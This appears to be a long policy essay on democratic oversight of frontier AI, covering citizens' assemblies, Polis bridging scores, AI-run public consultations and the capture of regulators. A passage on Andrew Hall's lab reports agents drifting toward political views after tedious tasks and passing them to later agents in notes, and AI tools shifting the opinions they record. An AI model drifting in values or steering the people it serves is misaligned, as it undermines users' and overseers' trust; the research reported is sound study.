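Even in Ireland, many recommendations lead to no change. The 2013 convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never held a referendum on it. In March 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care based on a later assembly's proposals, which the government had partly reworded.

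France's climate convention received a stronger promise but had less success. President Macron told its 150 members that he would submit their proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct implementation. They produced 149 proposals. The government's 2021 climate law used many of them but, as Ter-Minassian reports, weakened several important ones. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Members gave the government's use of their proposals an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

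Macron could not bind parliament, and a package that affected airlines, carmakers and builders gave many industries a reason to lobby against part of it. An AI assembly would probably have more influence if it answered one narrow question, such as whether companies may publish a model's files before evaluators have checked its safeguards, and attached a draft law to its answer. Ireland may provide a test, since a parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

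### How much power a process holds

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over. They illustrate it with rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company or agency writes them alone |
| L1 | The public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
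| L2 | The process writes the rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The process writes rules that the company cannot veto, provided they are feasible |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition arises, such as the planned deployment of a new model |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, with checks on one another |

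They place Meta's AI forums at L1, although two of them worked at Meta. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches L4 for those rulings, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. A fairly representative institution can therefore have much less power than one that isn't representative. Macron's promise sounded like L2 or L3 on this scale, but the convention got L1. Ireland's assemblies were also at L1, but binding referendums followed the most important ones.

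Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level is not always better, because binding an organisation to a badly run process can lock in a poor decision. They pair the scale with a list of questions about the process, such as whether participants were well informed and whether outsiders could manipulate them.

The scale helps assess the complaint that public consultation is only for show. The Odyssean Institute argues that AI companies set the agenda, get good publicity and keep all the power, so public feedback often ends up as market research. The institute promotes a rival process, but its criticism fits the evidence on Meta's forums well. Rose, who helped build Meta's programme, concedes that many early efforts seemed "nice to have" and were easily kept away from core decisions.

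The complaint is much weaker against L2 or above. Before a forum meets, a company could promise to adopt whatever participants decide on a named question or publish its reasons for refusing within 60 days. This would be a small burden, and outsiders could easily see whether the company kept its promise. A legislature could go further by creating an L4 process for frontier AI, in which a dangerous test result would automatically convene a panel, just as a trigger can automatically impose a hold on release.

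The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, doubts that more participation is worth the effort. He calls it "resource intensive" and would rather make government agencies themselves more democratic. His view is convincing for routine supervision, such as reading incident reports, which doesn't require citizens chosen by lot. It is less convincing for deciding how much risk a whole country should accept, because that is partly a moral question.

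### What lay people can judge

Critics also say that ordinary people do not know enough. Ter-Minassian sets out this argument, drawing on the physicist and philosopher Étienne Klein, who holds that scientists establish truth by testing rather than by agreement. Results from the forums partly support the critics. Participants in 2022 improved by about ten points on nine factual questions, but after the 2024 forum, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* found that participants still struggled with technical matters such as hallucinations, the false or nonsensical answers that AI sometimes produces.

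Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, helps show when a large group judges well. Suppose a question has a correct answer and 101 people vote on it independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. Adding voters therefore makes the majority more reliable if each person is even slightly better than a coin toss, but less reliable if most of them share a misconception. Members of an assembly also hear the same experts, so their mistakes are not independent, and a misleading briefing could affect all of them.

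That is a good reason not to ask an assembly whether a test result is valid. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) would have specialists diagnose technical incidents. Citizens would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits on emergency action in advance, and later review whether officials respected those limits.

In the earlier example, a test flagged 49 safe models along with 18 dangerous ones. Experts have to estimate those numbers and can help estimate the cost of each delay, but their expertise cannot settle whether it is fair to hold up the safe models, perhaps including a medical one, to stop the dangerous ones. An assembly could hear from patients, hospitals and companies and then recommend how many false alarms the law should tolerate.

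Even then, whoever presents the evidence has a lot of influence. Some members of France's climate convention felt that experts were steering their discussions. American grand juries, which decide whether a suspect should face trial for a serious crime, are a stronger warning. Federal grand juries have 16 to 23 citizens, who hear secret evidence and can serve for 18 months. This suggests that lay people can handle confidential material, but prosecutors control most of what the jurors hear. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. That is partly because prosecutors tend to bring only strong cases, but an AI panel that heard only from the company, or only from the regulator, might defer to it just as readily.

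### A panel that could meet within days

Assemblies are slow. Belgium's panel took eight weeks after its first session, and France's convention took more than eight months. Either would have missed the 45-day window in the earlier example, even without counting the time needed to recruit members. Ter-Minassian reports another objection, that high-stakes decisions about AI may need an immediate response from experts.

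The discussion itself can be short, though. Meta's first two forums each lasted a weekend, and much of the time before a forum goes into recruiting people and preparing materials. A standing panel would already have its members and could train them before an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 proposal for a permanent assembly of this kind in Britain. The proposal came out of a one-day meeting of 99 officials, academics and others. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes do not have to be slow if people invest in improving them.

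Since 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium has had a standing citizens' council of 24 people chosen by lot. Members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months, so the council always has experienced members. It chooses topics for separate citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament has to respond to their recommendations. Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. Both show that lay bodies can keep operating as their members change, but neither was designed to rule on a technical emergency within days.

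A panel for frontier AI might work as follows, with invented numbers. It has 300 trained members who serve for a year, with 100 leaving every four months. An official orders a 45-day hold on a dangerous model, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, so the panel has time to deliberate and doesn't need to act as fast as the official. Staff draw 100 of the 300 members by lot, and the group meets online over the next two weekends. By day 20 it votes on whether the danger justifies a longer hold, which leaves the official 25 days to act on the result.

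In the United States, the panel's vote would probably have to remain advisory. The Supreme Court has held that only properly appointed officers may exercise significant federal authority, and randomly chosen citizens would not be such officers. Congress could still require the official to answer the panel publicly and in writing before extending or ending the hold.

Meeting at short notice would also bring back the bias that comes with relying on volunteers, because people who can clear two weekends within days are more likely to be retired or to have flexible jobs, and less likely to be caring for small children. A 20-day sitting would also give companies and campaigners time to find and lobby the members, as activists did near the French convention's venue. Courts, which have long dealt with similar problems, can keep jurors' names private, and American law forbids employers to fire someone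 for serving on a federal jury. Congress could give panel members the same protection.

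## Using AI to gather and combine public views quickly

A trained panel of 100 citizens might reach a decision in 20 days, but everyone else in the country would have little part in it. Several researchers think AI can gather views from far more people in less time. A model can interview thousands of people at once, sort their opinions, draft a statement that most of them might accept, or act as an agent for a single citizen. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore considers a mainly online consultation the only format fast enough for a global discussion of AI. In the 2023 essay *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Aviv Ovadya grants that using AI to govern AI calls for caution, but argues that governance may not keep up without AI.

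### How Polis looks for common ground

The best-known tool is Polis, an open-source program from 2012 that does not need a chatbot. Participants see one short statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements for others to vote on but cannot reply to anyone, which leaves little room for quarrels. Taiwan's government used Polis to consult the public about Uber, and the results informed its national rules on ride-hailing.

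In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and ran for 11 days, and people typically spent about four minutes voting. The largest drew more than 33,000 supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany.

Polis looks for statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. It does this in four steps:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills each gap with that statement's average vote.
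2. It compresses the table into a two-dimensional map, using a technique called principal component analysis. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into between two and five groups. The method, k-means clustering, assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together.

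If S members of a group have voted on a statement and A of them agree, the estimated agreement rate is

p = (A + 1) / (S + 2),

and with k groups the statement's score is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting too much. A group with no votes gets a rate of one half, and a group with a single "agree" gets two thirds instead of 100%. The additions hardly change the rate in large groups.

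Suppose 80% of participants belong to one group and 20% to another, and they vote on two statements about AI.

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop all training of larger models" | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| "Test every larger model before its release" | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

The first statement wins a simple count, with 76% agreement overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%). The second scores more than twice as high on the product because both groups support it. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the measure is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

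The formula can also give a minority too much power, because it ignores the size of the groups. With four groups, a statement that has 95% support in three of them and 5% in the fourth scores 0.043. A statement with 50% support in every group scores higher, at 0.063, even if the fourth group is tiny. That is acceptable when organisers want ideas for a compromise. It would be a poor way to decide whether a dangerous model stays on hold, since a small group of enthusiasts could block a safety rule that nearly everyone else wanted.

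### Problems with the groups

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) found that Polis, which multiplies the approval rates of different groups, can rank a statement higher when most of the larger group rejects it. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and two statements each have 60 approvals. If the first has 60% approval in both groups, its product is 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve the second, its approval rates are 43% and 100%, and its product is 0.43.

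Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. In this example, the evenly supported statement would score higher, 0.60 to 0.43. But this method lets the group that agrees least determine the whole score. The two platforms can therefore recommend different policies from the same votes.

The results also depend on how Polis draws the groups. Blair and colleagues applied its measure to ballots from the 2007 French presidential election on which voters could approve several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval from across the political spectrum but ranked 11th out of 12 on the measure. The measure also became unreliable when participants had voted on fewer than half of the statements. In the Polis datasets in one public archive, the median share of statements voted on was 15.5%.

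Their alternative groups people by their votes on each of the other statements, instead of relying on one set of groups. For each of those statements, it checks how the statement being ranked does among people who approved and people who disapproved, then averages the results. In their tests, these rankings stayed much more stable when votes were missing.

Organisers influence the outcome too. Gelauff found that they wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation, and about half screened participants' statements before anyone else could vote on them. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it differed from the published number in 42 of 112 conversations. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a software bug also changed which statements people were likely to see.

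Polis is also easy to cheat in its basic form. It recognises participants by a cookie in their browser, so someone who deletes the cookie can vote again. A company that wanted its model back on the market could have AI agents vote thousands of times. An official consultation would need to verify who was voting, which would make it somewhat harder to take part.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link between vagueness and support across groups in four Polis datasets. This is some evidence against the common suspicion that statements win over opposing groups only because they are vague, like the Belgian panel's call for a "responsible" approach to AI.

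### What the trials changed

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to consult the public on principles for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, income and geography, voted on proposed rules or added their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The researchers turned widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and trained an experimental model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well in language and maths.

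That was good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but it had little lasting effect on who writes the rules. One clause reached a model that Anthropic deployed, but users had no part in the new constitution the company published in January 2026. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and the model itself.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways for the public to influence AI behaviour. One team's process, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), combined large online dialogues with AI drafting. The team used it to write guidelines on how chatbots should handle subjects such as medical advice. The process involved some 1,500 Americans, cost around $10,000 and took about two weeks, which would fit easily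 inside a 45-day hold on a model.

Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers, and it made modest changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company still chose which suggestions to accept.

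In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI can write a statement for a divided group. They named their system the "Habermas machine" after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. Participants criticised the statement, and the model revised it.

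Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The margin is small, but human mediators are scarce and a model can serve thousands of groups at once. The experiment did not test whether the statements were true or wise, and no government had promised to act on them.

In the biggest trial so far, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited every user of its Claude chatbot to talk to an AI interviewer during one week in December 2025. In all, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts by what people hoped for and feared. The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted to do better work, and the most common worry, at 27%, was that AI is unreliable.

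Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and that they reinforced existing work and led to a new study of users' wellbeing. It does not mention reversing any decision. In the interviews, people discussed their hopes and fears about AI in general but were not asked to rule on a particular training run or release.

Even as a demonstration of speed, the project was only partly convincing. Collecting the interviews took a week, but the results came out on March 18, about three months later. Anthropic finished a separate survey of the American public on December 11, 2025, and published it 183 days later. Neither study was meant for an emergency, and a government could demand results much sooner. But someone would still have to check the AI's work, and an official would have to decide how to respond to the results.

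Siddarth (2025) reports in *AI + Democracy* that the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth co-founded, has asked people in 70 countries how they feel about relationships between humans and AI. Religious respondents were much more opposed, which is useful to know if different countries want different rules. But Siddarth concludes that such exercises do little to constrain power, because the people who take part usually have no leverage over whoever asked the question.

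### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's plan, published in August 2026, would use companies' reach to start a global process that they would not finish. By June, ChatGPT alone had more than a billion monthly users. The plan has three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. **Consultation.** AI models ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models produce a short draft that also shows where regions disagree.
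2. **Online deliberation.** Participants discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators. They can correct it and replace reasons that the models supplied with their own.
3. **Assemblies.** Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, probably convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, changes or replaces the earlier text.

The world will at least have the first draft if AI advances faster than expected, and people can improve it if there is more time. Landemore acknowledges that a text based on an unrepresentative set of users would have limited legitimacy, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them.

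The comparison supports starting with an imperfect text, but it also shows how long flaws can take to fix. American women waited more than 130 years after the Constitution was written for a constitutional right to vote. A first draft also determines what later participants argue about. Someone who would rather not have powerful AI at all may find that the draft already assumes it will exist and covers only how to share the benefits.

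The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which activists and governments cite against each other. It could help legislators decide what should trigger a hold on a model. Even the plan's fastest tier would take months, too slow to stop a release next week, so the plan suits oversight between emergencies.

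### Hall's political superintelligence

The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall wants AI to change everyday politics as well. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he defines his goal as tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs and contest power. He divides the work into three layers:

- **Information.** AI helps voters and officials understand politics, much as printed books once did.
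- **Representation.** Each citizen has an AI agent that follows public meetings, comments on proposed regulations and tracks what elected representatives do.
- **Governance.** Binding rules limit the companies that own the AI, so that the agents answer to citizens.

Most people are too busy to attend a school board meeting, so a small and often extreme minority can dominate it. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall suggests that a "digital twin" with information about a person's views could narrow this gap in participation. Overnight, such an agent could read a 60-page draft rule on frontier AI, show its owner which two clauses matter and file a comment.

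Hall's own experiments show that today's agents are far from deserving that trust. When his lab asked models for voting advice in Japan, they all told left-leaning voters to choose the Communist Party. The party's newspaper is open to AI models, while the major news outlets block them. In another experiment, agents' advice on shareholder votes matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse it. Agents that did repetitive, thankless tasks began to express more Marxist views and passed these on in notes to later agents. The lab has not yet shown that this change affects the agents' work, but a citizen would not want a representative whose political views depended on how tedious its previous tasks were.

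Agents also struggled to govern together. Hall gave a group of them different goals and let them write their own rules. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing else done. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider cites research by the group Metagov suggesting that AI in governance mostly replaces the work of running a community with managing bots. Schneider has since become more hopeful about agents in online communities, if members write the agents' instructions and can overrule them by vote.

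Hall regards these as design problems to solve first in places where mistakes do little harm. That is sensible for agents that watch a city council, but less reassuring for frontier AI, where the agents may have to improve faster than the systems they are supposed to help people oversee. Hall opposes slowing AI down and discloses consulting income from Meta and from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are major donors to Leading the Future. These ties are a reason to want other groups to repeat his work, though they do not refute his argument, and many of his experiments count against his own hopes.

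### Eighty thousand users are not a public

All 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed already used Claude and chose to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had found enough value in AI to keep using it. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.35 percentage points, therefore means little for these interviews.

Polling only AI users can misstate public opinion. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans and weighted the answers to match the population. Overall, 64% worried that AI would take jobs. The share was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among people who did not use it at all. A survey of only daily users at work would therefore understate this worry by about ten points, however many people it reached.

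On some questions, AI users would represent the rest of the public fairly well. Among Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole public. But these heavy users were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped, so consulting only users would be most misleading on that question, which is one of the main ones an overseer has to ask.

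### The interviewer has values too

Models can distort answers even when the sample is good. Landemore reports that *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with World Values Survey data from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the data, and they tended to compress the world's range of moral views. Such a model's summary might describe a religious objection to AI companions as a worry about "wellbeing", which is a different argument.

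More participants do not correct this either. Suppose that a country is evenly split on a pause, and that a model sorts people's written answers. It records 10% of the opponents as supporters and 2% of the supporters as opponents. These error rates are invented. The model would report that

0.98 × 50% + 0.10 × 50% = 54%

of the public supports a pause, however many people answered. Human coders make mistakes too, but different coders tend to make different ones. If one model reads every answer, it can repeat the same mistake a million times.

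A model can also change the opinions it is supposed to record. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. An AI interviewer that suggests wording or chooses follow-up questions could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The order of questions may matter too. Anthropic's interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, and the company says this may have led people to dwell on the positive.

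These risks are greater when the company under review owns the interviewer. If the government used Claude to ask Americans whether an Anthropic model should stay on hold, people who disliked the answer would have good reason to doubt it. Personal agents have the same problem. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told an agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted any other institution listed.

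### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have tried out some of the proposed protections, but mostly in experiments or on old data.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Recruit a representative sample, or weight the answers | Anthropic did this in 2023 and in its YouGov survey |
| Publish the votes and the software | Polis allows this; Gelauff could study the routing bug but could not reproduce the groups |
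| Use several measures of common ground | Blair and colleagues compared measures on past votes |
| Let participants correct the AI's draft | The Habermas machine experiment included a round of criticism |
| Have models from several companies debate the draft and keep a record | Landemore suggests it, but warns that a few companies would still control the models |
| Check that agents keep to their owners' views | Hall's lab has run early experiments, with discouraging results |
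| Give agents a duty of loyalty to users, backed by technical checks | Hall proposes it; no trial yet |

Ownership is the hardest problem on this list, but a public body could reduce it by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The company under review could then not secretly change the model conducting the interviews. The best open models are some months behind the leading ones, which matters little for sorting comments, but they also carry values from their training. To find errors like the one in the 54% example, staff could have people label a few hundred randomly chosen answers and compare those labels with the model's.

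AI-assisted consultation can also supplement a citizens' panel. During Austria's 2022 climate assembly, which met over six weekends, more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that gave its members extra input. A panel on a dangerous AI model could work the same way. In the first week of a 45-day hold, a public body could invite a random sample of several thousand people to vote on statements and add their own. Panel members would then see objections none of them had thought of, along with the original comments, before their first weekend of discussion.

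## Keeping the overseers independent

A citizens' panel that reviews a hold on a dangerous model can only judge the evidence that evaluators and officials give it. If they want to please the company or the president, the panel may deliberate carefully and still get the answer wrong. This is the danger of capture, in which an overseer serves the companies it oversees or a political patron instead of the public.

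Overseers can have plenty of access and power and still be captured by the company they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure. Two Boeing pilots also misled the agency about flight control software that later contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

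An overseer of frontier AI could become just as dependent on the companies. It could also come to depend on the president, or on a circle of experts so small that most of them know each other.

### A standards body with no public overseer

In June 2026, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), proposed an independent organisation to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Industry would back it and the federal government would oversee it. By September, Google was planning a similar organisation with OpenAI and Anthropic, but without federal oversight.

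OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. According to the summary in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would certify outside auditors and set standards for testing and incident reports. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, but nobody had explained what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

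Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

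The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. Congress first allowed brokers to regulate themselves in this way in 1938, under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. It also hears appeals from brokers FINRA has punished and can remove FINRA's directors for serious failures.

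| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | Google's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | AI companies | Industry |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, if they deal with the public | Membership rules undecided | No, audits are voluntary |
| Public overseer | SEC | None | Federal government |

The table supports Austin's objection that the new authority lacks the part of FINRA that makes self-regulation work. But the SEC's supervision has not always been enough. Both the SEC and FINRA had warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars before it collapsed in 2009. FINRA's own review found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005.

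Public oversight can also slow a self-regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body. The AI authority would probably face the same limit if Congress gave it legal power to block a model, and the review would delay its response. Without that power, the authority could expel a member company immediately, but the company could still release the model.

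Self-regulation can also shut out competitors. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the authority's first evaluations, but some people in the industry fear that its standards will later become a barrier to entry. Leaving out open models means missing releases that nobody can recall, while standards written by three market leaders might demand paperwork that only they can afford. Requiring public approval of each standard and letting small developers object would help with both problems.

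### Paying evaluators without letting companies choose them

A company that hires its own evaluator can replace a strict one the next year. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, published in 2013. For one group of factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them fixed fees from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

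Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because owners expected the regulator to find out about violations. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the common fund.

The same system could work for frontier AI. A public body would charge each company a fee, assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat some tests. If 120 embedded evaluators cost $60 million a year, as in the earlier estimate, six companies would pay an average of $10 million each. The fee has to be compulsory because a company that could stop paying would have influence over the evaluators even if it didn't choose them.

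Suppose one of ten qualified evaluators is lenient. A company that knows which one, and can choose its evaluator, will pick that one. If a lottery assigns the evaluator instead, the chance of getting the lenient one falls to 10%, and if a different evaluator repeats the test, the two can't both be lenient. But if all ten evaluators trained together and share a blind spot, a lottery does nothing to correct it.

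Companies may resist giving up the choice of who oversees them. After inflated credit ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study having a third party assign rating agencies to the banks that needed ratings. The SEC finished the study in 2012 but never adopted the system, so banks kept choosing and paying the agencies that rated their products.

### The accord, the investigation and the testing centre

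The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 relies mostly on the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and leaves room for future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

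The accord also approves regular meetings at which the companies can set safety standards. Frontier companies had complained that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, made such cooperation risky. Austin compares the approval to a soft antitrust waiver, which the administration could withdraw if the companies used the meetings to agree on a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attended the signing. The next morning, the FTC revealed that it was investigating risks to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It planned to demand documents and make executives testify, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Days later, Trump appointed Ferguson to a new task force that manages the government's relationship with those companies.

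Meanwhile, the federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and part of the Commerce Department, was moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

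Some of these events are public record, while other claims rest on anonymous sources or on a critic's interpretation.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Six companies signed a voluntary accord | Public event and published text |
| The FTC is investigating AI companies | The agency confirmed it |
| The FTC is also investigating METR | Disputed between reports |
| The White House planned to move three CAISSI officials | A White House official, speaking to The Information |
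| CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to the White House | Two anonymous former officials |
| The administration uses the FTC to discourage a slowdown | Austin's interpretation of the sequence |
| The White House has changed or hidden a CAISSI finding | A fear among critics, with no public example |

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is investigating METR, the evaluator, as well as the companies. Reuters reports only that METR will receive a demand for information and testimony, which an agency can send to a witness as well as a target. The difference matters because an evaluator that fears prosecution may avoid findings that anger the administration.

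The timing is evidence against the accusation that the FTC opened its investigation to punish companies for asking to slow down. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start to the summer, and Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Amodei did not call for a slowdown until September. The FTC could still have timed the announcement as a warning. An unnamed FTC official also said "We need to win this SI race absolutely", which is an odd priority for a consumer protection agency.

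Ferguson explains his suspicion of the companies differently. He accuses them of frightening the public into supporting rules that would form a "moat" against smaller competitors. That is a legitimate concern for an antitrust agency, and an independent regulator might well have opened the same investigation after the Hugging Face attack. But the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so outsiders have little way to tell whether the agency is protecting consumers or carrying out the president's wishes.

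The evidence on CAISSI is worrying but incomplete. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its AI safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary, and ABC News notes that supporters think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, since officials who work near the president can act quickly when the president agrees with them. But they may find it much harder to report that a company the president has praised is about to release something dangerous.

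### Protecting an overseer from the president

Fixed terms are the usual protection for overseers, but in the United States they are weak unless the law also limits dismissal. Congress gave FBI directors ten-year terms in 1976, and Presidents Clinton and Trump each dismissed one early. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, an AI commissioner with a seven-year term might be no harder to dismiss than an FBI director.

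Congress could instead assign some testing to the Government Accountability Office, which is outside the executive branch. The head of the office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them early. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the office could not order a company to stop. But it could test models and publish the results, which would make it harder for CAISI or the Commerce Secretary to quietly ignore a danger.

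State governments can act without the president's agreement. Josephine Walker reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court on September 28 for a temporary order against OpenAI, arguing that the company's safety precautions were too weak. The request cited an Axios report, published two days earlier, that companies were investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Published information therefore helped a state act within days, and if a testing centre stops publishing, every state loses that kind of evidence.

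Several states acting together can be more powerful than one, as the tobacco lawsuits showed. Mississippi sued cigarette companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Four years later, after a national tobacco bill had failed in Congress, 46 states won a settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years. A company with influence in Washington would have needed it in dozens of state capitals too. But the states sued over illnesses that had already killed millions of people, and a four-year lawsuit is too slow to stop a model due for release next month. Having many attorneys general also makes capture harder, but it doesn't make each one impartial, because they have their own political ambitions.

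Citizen lawsuits have a similar record. In 1976 an environmental group won a court order that made the Environmental Protection Agency start regulating lead in the air, and the agency set a limit two years later. Such suits can force a captured agency to carry out a specific duty, but they work best when the deadline is clear and the harm is easy to prove. The day after Florida's request, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Josephine Walker. Suing the company avoids the need to persuade an agency first.

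### A small circle of experts

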